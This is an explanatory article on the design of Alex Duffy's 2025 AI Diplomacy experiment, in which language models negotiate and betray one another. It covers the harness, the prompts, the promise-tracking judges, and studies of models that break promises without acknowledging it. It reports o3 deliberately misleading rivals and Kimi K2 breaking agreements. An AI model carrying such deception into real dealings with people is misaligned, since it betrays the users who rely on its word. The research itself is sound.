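# How Alex Duffy's 2025 AI Diplomacy experiment was designed

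## The game, the people and the public launch

AI Diplomacy is a version of the board game Diplomacy in which large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, replace the human players. Seven models play at a time, each controlling one European country in 1901. They write messages to one another, make and break agreements, and order armies and fleets around a map. Alex Duffy, who then worked at the media and software company Every, released it with collaborators on June 5, 2025. They streamed the games live and published the code so that anyone could run their own. Duffy wanted to test how models behave when they compete, and to make something people would enjoy watching.

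Most of the design comes straight from the board game, and it makes little sense without the rules.

### The rules of Diplomacy

The American Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in the 1950s. Each of the seven players controls one "power": Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The board divides Europe into provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Each center supports one unit, either an army or a fleet, so a power's forces grow or shrink with the number of centers it holds. Every power starts with three centers and three units, except Russia, which has four of each. The other 12 centers start without an owner, and the early game is mostly a competition to capture them. The first power to hold 18 centers, one more than half, wins.

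A game year has two main turns, spring and fall. In each turn, players first talk, openly or in private, and then write secret orders, which are all revealed and take effect at the same time. Every's launch page, *AI Diplomacy*, lists the four possible orders for newcomers: hold (stay in place), move (enter a neighboring province), support (add strength to another unit's hold or move in a neighboring province) and convoy (a fleet carries an army across the sea).

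Diplomacy uses no dice. Each unit has a strength of 1, each valid support adds 1, and the higher total wins. Suppose an Italian army in Venice attacks Trieste, the Austrian port next door, where an Austrian fleet has orders to hold. The strengths are tied at 1, which favors the defender, so the army stays in Venice. If a second Italian army in Tyrolia, which borders Trieste, supports the attack, Italy wins 2 to 1 and takes Trieste, and the fleet has to retreat or disband. If Austria anticipates this, it could use an army in Vienna to support the fleet, making the strengths 2 against 2, so the attack fails. That army could instead attack Tyrolia, which cancels the Italian support even if the attack on Tyrolia fails.

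Italy begins with only three units to cover its whole position, so the supporting army in Tyrolia may well have to belong to another player. If it is German, Germany can promise the support during the talks and then write a different order, and Italy will find out only when all the orders are revealed. No rule punishes Germany for this. Players still have to trust someone, or they will be stuck at 1 against 1 for most of the game, but if they trust everyone, they will eventually lose a province to an ally. The arithmetic of Diplomacy is simple, but the game is hard to play well because all the uncertainty comes from the other players.

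It is also why AI researchers took an interest in the game before today's chatbots existed. They distinguish "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players only give orders, from "full-press" Diplomacy, in which they negotiate freely. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) of Google DeepMind reported in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that artificial players cooperate better when they can negotiate, and that penalties for broken promises help keep them honest. Duffy's version is full-press, and the models negotiate in ordinary English.

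Human Diplomacy tournaments allow a draw, but Duffy explains in Every's *Transcript* of a podcast interview that his models were told a draw was impossible. The Claude models kept proposing one anyway.

### From a suggestion to a working game

The idea came from two AI researchers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had proposed testing LLMs by having them play games against each other instead of answering fixed lists of questions. Noam Brown, also of OpenAI, suggested Diplomacy. In *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), Every later named Karpathy's work as the project's inspiration.

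Brown had worked at Meta on Cicero, the best-known AI system for Diplomacy, which the company presented in 2022. Cicero combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, small by 2025 standards, with a separate planning program, and Meta trained it on records of games between people. Meta reported that over 40 games against 82 anonymous human opponents, Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero sent about 130 messages a game, but Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it succeeded mainly because of better strategy and much less because of its ability to communicate.

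Duffy and his collaborators instead took general-purpose models as the companies supplied them and gave them the game as text. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the research paper that grew out of the project, writing that earlier systems all needed some training specific to the game. Meta wanted to know whether a machine built for Diplomacy could compete with people, whereas Duffy wanted to know how models that millions of people already used for email and programming would behave in a contest that rewards deceit. He and his collaborators did no extra training on Diplomacy because it would have defeated that purpose.

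Duffy was Every's head of AI training, and he taught the staff of Every's consulting clients how to use AI. He had earlier co-founded an AI education company. In the interview with Every, he says he started on the game in spring 2025, got encouraging responses on X, and then contacted Tyler Marques, a developer he had known for years. Marques built both the part that viewers see and the software behind it.

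Sam Paech, an independent AI researcher, and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, an Oxford researcher who had studied how LLMs play strategic games, joined as the work went on. A question from Paech led the team to rewrite what it was telling the models about the board. Both became co-authors of the later paper, along with Marques, Ishana Shastri, Elizabeth Karpinski and Matthew Lyle Olson. Every announced the project to software enthusiasts on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, where it also thanked Oam Patel and the team behind TextArena, a collection of text-based games for LLMs.

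### The launch and the livestream

The launch consisted of an essay by Duffy, a page explaining the game, and a live broadcast on Twitch, a site best known for video game streams. The company Every listed 18 models, and seven played in each game.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 |
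| DeepSeek | R1 (the May 2025 version), V3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, QwQ-32B |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 |
| Nous Research | DeepHermes 3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 |

These models were a fair cross-section of what the public could use in mid-2025, from the most expensive models to ones that run on a single good computer. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

A Diplomacy game between AI models produces a long text file, and the team worked hard to make it entertaining to watch. Duffy made the first displays, which he calls clunky, and Marques replaced them with an interactive 3D map that runs in a web browser, built with the Three.js programming library. A synthetic voice narrated the game. Duffy spent about six hours with Udio, an AI music generator, and a couple more with mixing software to make a 20-minute "space ballad" that could loop in the background while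 people did something else. He drew inspiration from two other unusual Twitch hits, "Twitch Plays Pokémon", in which more than a million people jointly controlled one game, and an endless AI-generated imitation of the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

*How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) puts the live audience at 50,000. In October Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, wrote of "almost 50,000" viewers and more than 60,000 readers of the essay. These are the company's own figures. The viewer counts appear to be totals for the whole stream, so they don't show how many people watched at any one time or for how long.

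Duffy went to such trouble over a test partly because he wanted people outside the field to follow it. He mentions his barber, who kept asking him whether AI could be trusted. On the Product Hunt page, Every complained that ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, are hard to understand and have little to do with how people use AI. Viewers of AI Diplomacy need no training to see that Italy has told Germany one thing and done another. The display also showed the models' messages and some of the reasoning behind their moves, so the audience could see a betrayal coming when the victim could not.

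The other part is a theory of how benchmarks gain influence. In his launch essay for Every, Duffy argues that they spread like memes. Somebody sets up a test, others try their favorite model on it, and soon the AI companies are working to improve their results, because they optimize for whatever people treat as important. He points to the programmer Simon Willison, who for years had asked each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Google mentioned the pelican at its developer conference in May 2025. On this view, a benchmark needs an audience, since even a careful test won't change the next model if nobody has heard of it. Once companies care about a test, though, they can train for it, and Duffy describes how a model that succeeds 10% of the time can supply the examples that bring its successor to 90%. Because models win Diplomacy partly by lying, anyone training them on the game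 would need to be careful about which behavior they reward.

Sources differ on how many games were played. In the launch essay, Duffy counts 15 runs, which lasted from one to 36 hours. Every (2025) told its newsletter readers that same week about "dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each", and on Product Hunt the number was given as "countless". Perhaps the larger figures include trial games from the months of development and Duffy counted only the games he considered complete, but neither he nor Every explains the difference.

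The lengths are easier to believe because, in one game the newsletter describes, o3 played Italy for more than 40 game years. That is over 80 turns, each with negotiations among up to seven models.

The difference between 15 games and "dozens" matters for judging particular models. Fifteen games have 105 seats. If these were divided evenly among 18 models, each would play fewer than six games, too few to try all seven countries. The countries are far from equal: Austria-Hungary sits in the middle of the board with neighbors on all sides, while England is surrounded by sea. With three dozen games, the average would rise to 14 per model, or two turns at each country, against a different mix of opponents every time. Either way, the streamed games were much better suited to producing memorable episodes than to ranking the models.

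### What the team opened

Every described the project at launch as "completely open source", but an early commenter on Product Hunt who wanted to see the code found that the link didn't work. By June 25 Duffy was inviting readers to look through both the program and the exact prompts, the written instructions given to the models. The prompts matter as much as the program because readers can use them to check whether the models were told to scheme.

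Duffy and colleagues built on Python Diplomacy, an open-source engine by Philip Paquette that checks orders and works out the results of each turn. They say that their release respects the engine's license, which is AGPLv3. SourcePulse's *AI_Diplomacy* entry, a summary in a directory of software projects, lists the same license for the whole project. AGPLv3 lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version or runs one as an online service must offer its source code on the same terms.

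The project and its code have changed owners. Duffy's June article linked to a guide to the code under the GitHub account Alx-AI, apparently his own, and the project's introductory file still describes it as part of Every's organization on GitHub, which hosts the code. By August 2025, when Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) circulated the first version of their paper, the code's address belonged to Good Start Labs. Duffy and Marques founded that company to build games for evaluating and training AI. Every announced the spin-off that October, with $3.6 million from investors including Every. Good Start Labs' *AI Research Through Gaming* page now lists AI Diplomacy as the company's most popular repository.

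The August version of the paper links only to the code, while the version published in 2026 adds a collection of game results, which Paech hosts separately. According to Every, many people asked for data after the launch, and their interest persuaded Duffy that it could support a business. Good Start Labs has since evaluated models for OpenAI and Cohere, which also donated computing credits for the paper's experiments. The paper states that its funders had no say in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The code, prompts and results are all public, so outsiders can check much of that work.

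## How a turn works and what each model is told

The language models in Duffy's experiment played Diplomacy entirely through text, so his team built a harness, a program that turns the state of the game into written prompts and the models' replies into legal orders. Because a model retains nothing between requests, it has only the information about the game that the harness includes in that turn's prompts.

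### The talks

A turn begins with negotiation. The harness prompts all seven models for messages at the same time, and each can write privately to one power or globally to all of them. At launch, Every allowed each model up to five messages, private or global, per negotiation phase, so no model could write privately to all six rivals in one phase. For the later benchmark, Duffy and colleagues ran three rounds of messages before each set of orders, a limit they chose to save money and reduce variation between games.

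Everyone writes at once, so a message can get a reply only in the next round. In the earlier example, Italy wants to attack Trieste and Germany has an army in Tyrolia. Italy asks Germany for support in the first round, Germany agrees in the second, and Italy confirms the plan in the third. But Germany can also warn Austria in the third round, when Austria can no longer reply to anyone before orders are due.

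The negotiation prompt asks for one or more messages, "preferably several", that advance the model's interests. The model should first answer any messages the harness has marked as needing attention, and keep its conversations consistent, unless it chooses to ignore someone. Its reply has to be in JSON, a format that programs can read, with labeled fields for the message type, recipient and text.

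### What a model remembers

After a round of talks, the harness sends each model a separate request for a summary, along with the board, the model's diary, the messages of that round, and the model's current goals and relationships. The model must write down what the talks produced, what it intends to do this turn, how it now rates each other power, and its overall goals. The stated intentions must cover any moves it has agreed to and whether it means to carry them out. A model playing Germany that has promised Italy support but plans to withhold it should therefore write that down before it gives any orders.

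The summary matters because the model will not see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders. Duffy and colleagues explain this in the prompt and ask the model to pass the key information to its "future self". Suppose Germany's summary records that Italy is friendly and wants help, but not that it wants help attacking Trieste. Germany may then support the wrong move, and Italy will mistake the error for a broken promise.

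It is not entirely clear how much of the negotiation the order prompt leaves out. The template that supplies the board to that prompt also has a slot for the current round's messages, so a model may still see the latest exchange. The paper does not specify what goes into that slot when the models write their orders.

The team arrived at the relationship ratings by asking what people keep in mind while they play. Duffy writes that one obvious answer was whether the other players are allies, enemies or neutral. The models choose among five words, which the harness stores as numbers: enemy (-2), unfriendly (-1), neutral (0), friendly (1) and ally (2). According to the published version of the paper by Duffy and colleagues, most ratings are neutral at the start of a game and move toward the extremes later.

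Each model rates its relationships privately, and the two sides' ratings often differ. In more than 40% of its relationships, GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated it. Llama 4 Maverick rated the other power higher about as often, for instance as an ally when that power rated it only as friendly. Moonshot's Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model each matched the other power's rating 60% to 70% of the time. Nearly all the models rated their rivals lower as their own territory grew, with Claude Opus 4 as the exception.

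The harness includes these scores in the model's later prompts. If a model has labeled Austria an enemy, that label appears in its prompt when it decides where to send its armies, so the rating could help cause the hostility it records.

The private diary, which the other players cannot read, covers a longer span. In it, a model sets out its goals and reflects on past moves, negotiations and their outcomes. The harness uses the entries to summarize what happened each turn. A screenshot Duffy published shows the diaries of Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing France, and o3, playing Italy, as each planned to betray the other. The harness condenses the diary once per game year because, in a 40-year game, the full text would leave no room for anything else.

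### Orders, results and failed replies

The models then write their orders in standard Diplomacy notation, where "A PAR - PIC" sends the army in Paris to Picardy. To reduce mistakes, the prompt lists the legal moves of every unit the model controls and the ways its units can support one another. The model has to work out from the map how its units can support another power's units, because the prompt doesn't list those options.

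This makes orders to cooperate harder to write than orders to attack. If Germany wants to keep its promise, it cannot copy an order from the list. It has to write one in which the army in Tyrolia supports the army in Venice into Trieste, with every unit and province correct. Italy then has to order exactly that attack, or the German support, though legal, has no effect. About half of the support orders for attacks succeeded in the games that Duffy and colleagues analyzed. The others failed because an enemy attack cut the support or drove the supporting unit out, or because the order was legal but no matching attack was ordered.

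The order prompt also covers a few rules that are easy to get wrong. Only one unit should move into a target province, while the others support it. Three provinces have two separate coasts, and an order sending a fleet to one of them has to name the coast. The model can reason in ordinary prose at any length before listing its orders in JSON, whereas the prompts for messages and summaries accept only JSON. Duffy concluded from the project that strict output formats make models perform worse, and that reasoning step by step greatly reduces the number of things they make up.

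Once all the orders are in, the Python Diplomacy engine resolves them together. The harness adds every power's orders and their outcomes to a history that the models can read in later turns. Italy can learn from this history that Germany broke its promise, provided that Italy's notes still contain the promise.

If a model takes longer than 30 seconds, returns text that the program cannot read, or orders something illegal, the harness tries once more. If the second attempt also fails, the unit holds or, during negotiation, the model sends no message. This keeps one bad reply from stopping a game with seven players, but the other players cannot tell a failed reply from a deliberate hold or silence. If the statistics on holding include these defaults, some of the apparent caution is due to technical errors.

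In the benchmark, the engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid, depending on the model. For most models, the number of invalid orders per turn rose with the number of units they commanded, but OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro showed almost no increase.

### Turning the board into text

The team's first description of the board converted the map into tables of every territory, unit and possible move, which grew longer each turn. With this description, games froze mid-move, and the models acted more or less at random. Many of their orders broke basic rules.

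Sam Paech then asked Duffy whether he could play the game himself from the text they were giving the models. Duffy could not, so the team rebuilt the description in plain text around what a human player would want to know, covering who controls what, which territories connect, and which moves matter now. Duffy calls this telling the models a story.

The harness describes one territory at a time, from the point of view of the power that holds it. Duffy and colleagues use an Italian army in Venice as an example.

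| Part of the description | Content for Venice |
|---|---|
| The territory | A coastal province with a supply center, held by Italy |
| Units present | One Italian army |
| Neighboring territories | Tyrolia, which nobody controls, and Trieste, which Austria controls and where an Austrian fleet could support or contest a move |
| Nearest foreign units | The fleet in Trieste, next door, and an Austrian army in Vienna, by way of Tyrolia and Bohemia |
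| Nearest supply centers to capture | Trieste, held by Austria, and Tyrolia, held by nobody |

A person looking at the map can see most of this at a glance. A model given only a list of provinces would have to trace the connections itself for every unit, every turn. The harness traces them in advance with a program that finds the shortest path to each target, accounting for whether the unit is an army or a fleet. It leaves the judgment to the model. The description of Venice, for example, doesn't indicate whether attacking Trieste is a good idea or whether Austria can be trusted.

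However, the example is not a reliable guide to the map. In the standard game, Tyrolia has no supply center and borders Vienna directly, and Venice has several more neighbors than the two listed. Perhaps the authors shortened the text by hand to fit the page.

A longer sample in the appendix looks more like real output. It describes a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, with all the listed units in their starting positions, and names the units that could support each of the fleet's possible moves, including Turkish and Austrian ones. A model can see whom to ask for help, though the foreign power gets no ready-made order for giving it. The sample's list of nearby centers omits Rumania, which borders Sevastopol and is unowned at the start of the game. If the models received that text in actual games, it would have directed Russia toward more distant targets instead of the obvious first one.

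Along with these descriptions, the harness provides all unit positions, the centers each power holds, the current season, the year the game will end, past orders, and the model's goals, relationships and recent diary entries. It also includes an explanation of why the model should protect its home centers, the ones it started with. A power can build new units only in home centers that are empty and under its control.

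Small models benefited most from this work. The game was meant to run on models with about 24 billion parameters, which fit on a good home computer, and with the new text these models could reliably finish a game. In August 2025, Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* described the principle as giving the models all the information they need "and nothing more".

### The standing instructions

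The system prompt is a standing instruction that sets the model's role for the whole game. The standard version in the paper is a few lines long. It names the power the model is playing and sets the goal of "world domination" through control of 18 supply centers. It also advises the model to expand aggressively, give every unit an order, and avoid passive holds. The order prompt repeats the 18-center goal, insisting that "Nothing else will do," and adds that holds tend to be wasted.

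Duffy and colleagues describe these baseline prompts as simple, with minimal instruction, and say they used them in the benchmark to avoid biasing the models' behavior. The prompts are short, but they aren't neutral, because telling a model to dominate the world and expand aggressively advises it on style as well as describing how to win. A more neutral prompt would state that 18 centers win the game and leave the model to decide how to get them.

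The paper documents these prompts as they stood in August 2025, two months after the livestream, and does not state whether the June games used the same wording. Duffy opened his essay for Every with a message from DeepSeek's R1, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", and wrote that the model had chosen aggression "unprompted". If the June prompts already called for aggressive expansion, the general idea came from them and R1 added the theatrical threat.

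### How much the wording matters

The team discouraged holding because many models kept more than half of their units in place by default, and a power that never moves cannot capture anything. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little Diplomacy strategy. They rewrote the instructions three times, each time more forcefully, and recorded how often Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, ordered its units to hold.

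| Prompt | What changed | Holds as a share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | A ranking of actions, with support for the model's own attacks ahead of support for allies | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Holds described as wasted turns, and failed attacks as useful because they force enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | A claim that holding never wins, a demand to name how many centers the model will capture, and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

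By the third version, moves had risen to 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders, which left less than 10% for supports and convoys combined. The model had become much more active, but it still rarely used support orders, on which alliances depend.

The instructions in version 3 are poor Diplomacy advice if taken literally. They include the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and call the model's units "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holding is sometimes the right move, as for the Austrian fleet in Trieste when Vienna supports it. But the models had been so passive that exaggerated encouragement to attack improved their results. Devstral-Small, another small Mistral model, won three of ten games as France with the baseline prompts and nine of ten with version 3, and it captured nearly twice as many supply centers. Ten games per version is a small sample, but if the wording made no difference, a gap that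 large would turn up only about one time in 50.

The share of moves that succeeded also rose with each version for all the models tested, and Mistral-Small's success rate for support orders rose by 18% with version 3. The authors take this as evidence that better prompts can greatly improve play without any training. It is also evidence that a model's record depends heavily on how its instructions are written. A page of blunt encouragement was enough to make Devstral-Small win, though its earlier record of seven losses in ten games might have suggested that it couldn't play Diplomacy.

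In a separate experiment the team looked for changes that would reduce failed orders. It had Devstral-Small play all seven powers and replayed a single moment of a game many times with different prompts. Three changes helped:

- repeating the list of possible moves in a short form, after the longer description that already contained it
- explaining what support orders are for and how to write them, with 12 examples
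- removing the history of past orders from the order prompt

The first change added no information, so the model's difficulty must have been in finding the moves in a long text. The second was meant to fix support orders, but it had little effect on them and mostly improved ordinary moves. The third took information away. Duffy and colleagues had noticed that models tended to be influenced by the orders of earlier rounds. A human player would study that history for signs of a rival's intentions, but it was apparently misleading the models. The three changes worked best together, but the benchmark kept the baseline prompts.

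The choice of prompt changed which model did best. The team compared plain and aggressive instructions over 20 games per model, with each model playing France. Every reported that GPT-5 went from a weak player with the plain instructions to a strong one with the aggressive version. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 that can read very long prompts did best on the plain instructions, while o3 had the best results overall.

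## What the games were meant to test, and what counts as a lie

In his launch essay for Every, Duffy wrote that he wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. On the launch page, Every was more specific about trust, asking whether models built as faithful assistants would "remain true to their word" when they had to compete, or lie to reach their goals.

In Diplomacy these two aims conflict. A model can keep every promise and lose all its territory, or lie its way to the 18 centers needed to win. To judge trustworthiness, someone has to compare what each model promised with what it did, because the final position on the board only shows how well it played.

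Duffy's essay also lists five qualities of a good benchmark, and each has a counterpart in the design.

| Quality | Design feature that serves it |
|---|---|
| Multifaceted | Negotiation, planning and tactics all matter, so there are several ways to win |
| Accessible | Viewers can follow a betrayal from the map, the narration and messages in plain English |
| Generative | Every game produces new messages, diaries and orders, which could serve as training data |
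| Evolutionary | The opponents are also models, so the game gets harder as models improve |
| Experiential | A model has to act in a long game shaped by its own earlier moves and promises, instead of answering separate questions |

The third quality raises a practical problem. Before using these records to train a model to be honest, someone would have to label the lies, which is harder than it sounds.

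### When a broken promise is a lie

Suppose Germany promises to support Italy's attack on Trieste, and the support never arrives. Italy can't tell from the board whether Germany lied, changed its mind or made a mistake. The promise was a lie if Germany's private notes show that it never intended to help. Germany changed its mind if it meant to help until Austria made a better offer in the last round of talks. It made a mistake if it tried to help but named the wrong province in its order.

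Bluffing is harder to separate from lying, because a bluffer also knows that the statement is false. The difference is that the players have accepted a game that allows bluffing. As Meta explained when it presented Cicero, no agreement in Diplomacy is binding, so players can misrepresent their plans. Few people would call a poker player dishonest for betting heavily on a weak hand. For the same reason, a false promise in Diplomacy is poor evidence that a model would deceive its user about an invoice.

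The models made some promises only to persuade. In one game that Duffy and colleagues describe, o3 was playing Russia and had nearly beaten Turkey, played by Kimi K2. o3 urged Turkey to disband a fleet in return for an "honourable exit" and a promise that nobody would pester it in future games. Kimi K2 accepted, but o3 had no way to keep this promise because the models remember nothing from one game to the next.

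The harness helps to separate these cases because it records each model's messages, private notes and orders. Comparing the messages with the orders shows whether the model kept its promise, and the notes may show why. The relationship ratings, which Duffy introduced to track trustworthiness, are less useful because they record only what the other players believe, and a successful liar would be rated highly.

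Even a model's notes don't always show whether it lied, because it writes them after sending its messages. If it promises to help Italy and then notes that it won't, it may have lied or changed its mind since making the promise. The evidence of a lie is much stronger when the model writes such a note after one round of talks and then repeats the promise in the next.

A bigger problem is that the summary prompt includes a direct question about whether the model intends to honor its agreements. The answer is exactly the evidence a researcher needs, but the question also presents breaking an agreement as a normal option, perhaps to a model that had not considered it. Duffy and colleagues could measure this effect by replaying the same moment with and without the question, but they report no such comparison.

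Leaving the question out also has a drawback, because models often break their word without mentioning it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six short games about sharing costs or resources. Each model saw which action it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its real action in private. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 then rated their written reasoning on a five-level scale, from no mention of the announcement, through neutral phrases such as "changing mind", to explicit talk of lying or calculation about what others could see. When they departed from the announcement, most of the models did not acknowledge most of the time that they were breaking a promise.

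Shi and colleagues count every departure from an announcement as a lie, a much broader definition than one based on intention. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. In two of the games, every departure that benefited the model left the group no worse off. The 56.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often models set out to deceive. The omissions in the models' reasoning are still relevant to Duffy's design, because a diary's failure to mention a promise doesn't show that the model broke it innocently.

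A model can also mislead without making any promise. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which two models fight a war with limited information about each other, compares each message with what the sender did in the same half-turn. Models mentioned building a missile silo much less often than other routine actions, and wrote about the economy instead. A search for broken promises would miss this omission, since the messages could all be true.

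### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues built a promise tracker to measure how reliable the models were. They applied it to eight games for each of four models, with the model always playing France, and used two instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges. The first judge looks for promises in France's messages and sorts them into four types. If it finds several, the tracker keeps the one with the highest confidence. The second judge compares that promise with France's next set of orders and marks it kept or broken. The betrayal rate is the share of promises marked broken.

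The average rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The rate varied widely by type of promise.

| Model | Defense (non-aggression or protection) | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
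| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These figures do not show how often the models lied. The judges' prompts include neither the diary nor the private summaries, which are the best evidence of intention that the harness collects. The second judge labels some broken promises as opportunistic and others as made under pressure, but they all count equally toward the betrayal rate.

The judge also counts a failure to act as a broken promise. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write a support order, which is one of the harder orders to write. Support made up 35% of Mistral-Small's promises, although the model rarely used support orders in the prompt experiments. It broke 76% of those promises, which may reflect a poor grasp of the rules more than dishonesty.

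Duffy and colleagues instead suggest that models understand when keeping a promise would put them at a strategic disadvantage, and so break the promises that would restrict them most. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that couldn't write a support order would produce much the same numbers.

The first judge's definition of a promise inflates the rate further because it includes proposals that begin with "Let's" or "We should". If France suggests a joint attack, Italy refuses, and France drops the idea, the tracker could record a betrayal. It could also record one when a power doesn't carry out a conditional promise because the other side didn't do its part.

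The figures for defense and neutrality are more informative, because breaking those promises usually takes a hostile order. Kimi K2 broke them more than two and a half times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the two models were nearly equal on joint attacks. Kimi K2 also made more promises of the kinds that all the models tended to break, but this explains only a small part of the overall gap. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi K2 and broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 40% overall, still well below Kimi's 51.2%. So the two models do seem to differ in how far they hold back when they have promised to, though eight games as a single country is weak evidence.

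The judge itself is only moderately consistent. Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three temperatures, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, and found 84% agreement. The corresponding Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.5. It is calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, and GPT-4o achieved half of the possible improvement on that. The test also compared GPT-4o only with itself. A judge that misunderstood Diplomacy in the same way every time would score perfectly, and only a comparison with human players could reveal the mistake.

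### The ultimatum to Italy

The tracker would probably have missed the betrayal that the paper describes in most detail. Kimi K2 played France, and the much smaller Devstral-Small played Italy. In fall 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, France offered to move its army in Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. France warned that if Italy refused, Munich, Venice and Trieste would "all be French by 1907".

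The offer was strange because Tuscany is Italian territory next to Rome, but Italy complied with all of it. In spring 1908 France invaded, and Kimi K2 wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and could move on Rome with support from a fleet.

The tracker checks only the orders that immediately follow a promise. In fall 1906, France apparently moved its army to Tuscany as promised, so the judge would have marked the promise as kept, even though the invasion came three turns later. The tracker should catch a quicker betrayal, such as when o3 offered Turkey a ceasefire in exchange for Constantinople, then took the city the next turn and also moved against Ankara.

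Duffy and colleagues conclude that, against weaker opponents, Kimi K2 treats agreements as temporary conveniences. The invasion did break the peace that France had offered. But the diary entry they quote explains the attack in 1908, and doesn't show what Kimi K2 intended when it made the offer. It may have planned the invasion from the start or seen the opportunity later. It might even have lost track of the agreement, because the harness condenses each diary once a year and would have done so twice by then. The private summary from fall 1906 might show what it intended at the time.

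### Deceptive models or a deceptive game

Every's account of the livestream focuses mostly on the models' character. On Product Hunt, Every called o3 a "master manipulator" and reported that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. In one game, according to Every's newsletter, o3 led a coalition to stop Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while secretly protecting Germany from elimination. It then changed course and won the game itself. The press repeated this interpretation, though Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play a strategy game* also compared the experiment to a Rorschach test that reveals biases from the models' training and viewers' projections.

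There is good evidence that o3 deceived on purpose at least once, which meets the strict definition of a lie. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report that wrongly calls the model "ChatGPT 3.0", says o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse".

The game rewards deception whoever is playing, so deceiving other players doesn't show that o3 has a deceitful character. Bachrach and Kramár tested programs that made agreements and then ignored them, and found that they did significantly better than honest negotiators. The most successful programs had no personality to speak of and simply calculated good moves, assuming everyone else would keep their word. The rules don't reward cooperation and betrayal equally, though Every told readers they were "equally valid strategies", and the standard prompts also encourage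 aggressive expansion. In their ethics statement, Duffy and colleagues write that the framework "intentionally elicits" betrayal and persuasion, among other strategic behaviors.

Duffy made the game even harsher by telling the models that a draw was impossible, and neither the launch rules nor the later scoring recognizes one. The published prompts don't mention draws, though their insistence on 18 centers suggests the same thing. A draw is the only outcome that lets allies stay loyal to the end. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) make the same point about the standard game in *Welfare Diplomacy*, where they write that players cannot cooperate indefinitely unless a coalition is playing for a draw. Under tournament rules, Claude's preference for peace might have earned it a share of a draw.

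o3 apparently used a draw as bait. Firstpost reports that Claude began one game as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro, until o3 persuaded it to switch sides with the prospect of a four-way draw. o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won. If o3 remembered that a draw was impossible, its offer was a lie from the moment it made it, whatever orders it gave afterward. But Claude had received the same instruction and believed the offer, so models could evidently overlook that rule, and o3 may have done so too.

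The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, since o3 and Claude played the same game and behaved differently. The other models tended to rate rivals lower as they grew, but Claude Opus 4 didn't, which fits its peaceful reputation. However, the promise tracker covered neither o3 nor any Claude model, so there are no betrayal rates to support the project's best-known contrast, between o3 and Claude.

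One benchmark result fits poorly with o3's reputation for manipulation. When the players could not talk, o3 clearly outperformed Kimi K2, but when they could talk, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Another possibility is that Kimi K2 gained more from talking. Neither explanation suggests that manipulation was o3's main strength.

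DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence that models have fixed personalities, since Every noticed that its manner changed with the country it played. Its "unprompted" threat to burn a fleet in the Black Sea "tonight" was probably a bluff. Every reports that R1 opened a game with the threat, but no fleet starts in the Black Sea, and one that moved there on the first turn could not be destroyed that same turn.

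Models also bluff when the prompt doesn't urge them to be aggressive. In *Age of LLM*, the prompt gave only the rules, yet about 28% of the messages that losing models sent in their final turn contained threats or boasts. This makes it less likely that Duffy's wording alone produced the bluffing, though those models were fighting a war they could win by force.

### A version that rewards peace

Mukobi and colleagues had already built a version of Diplomacy that rewards peace. After each winter, a player earns points equal to its supply centers minus its units. A player with five centers and three units, for example, gets two points. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can, regardless of who has the most.

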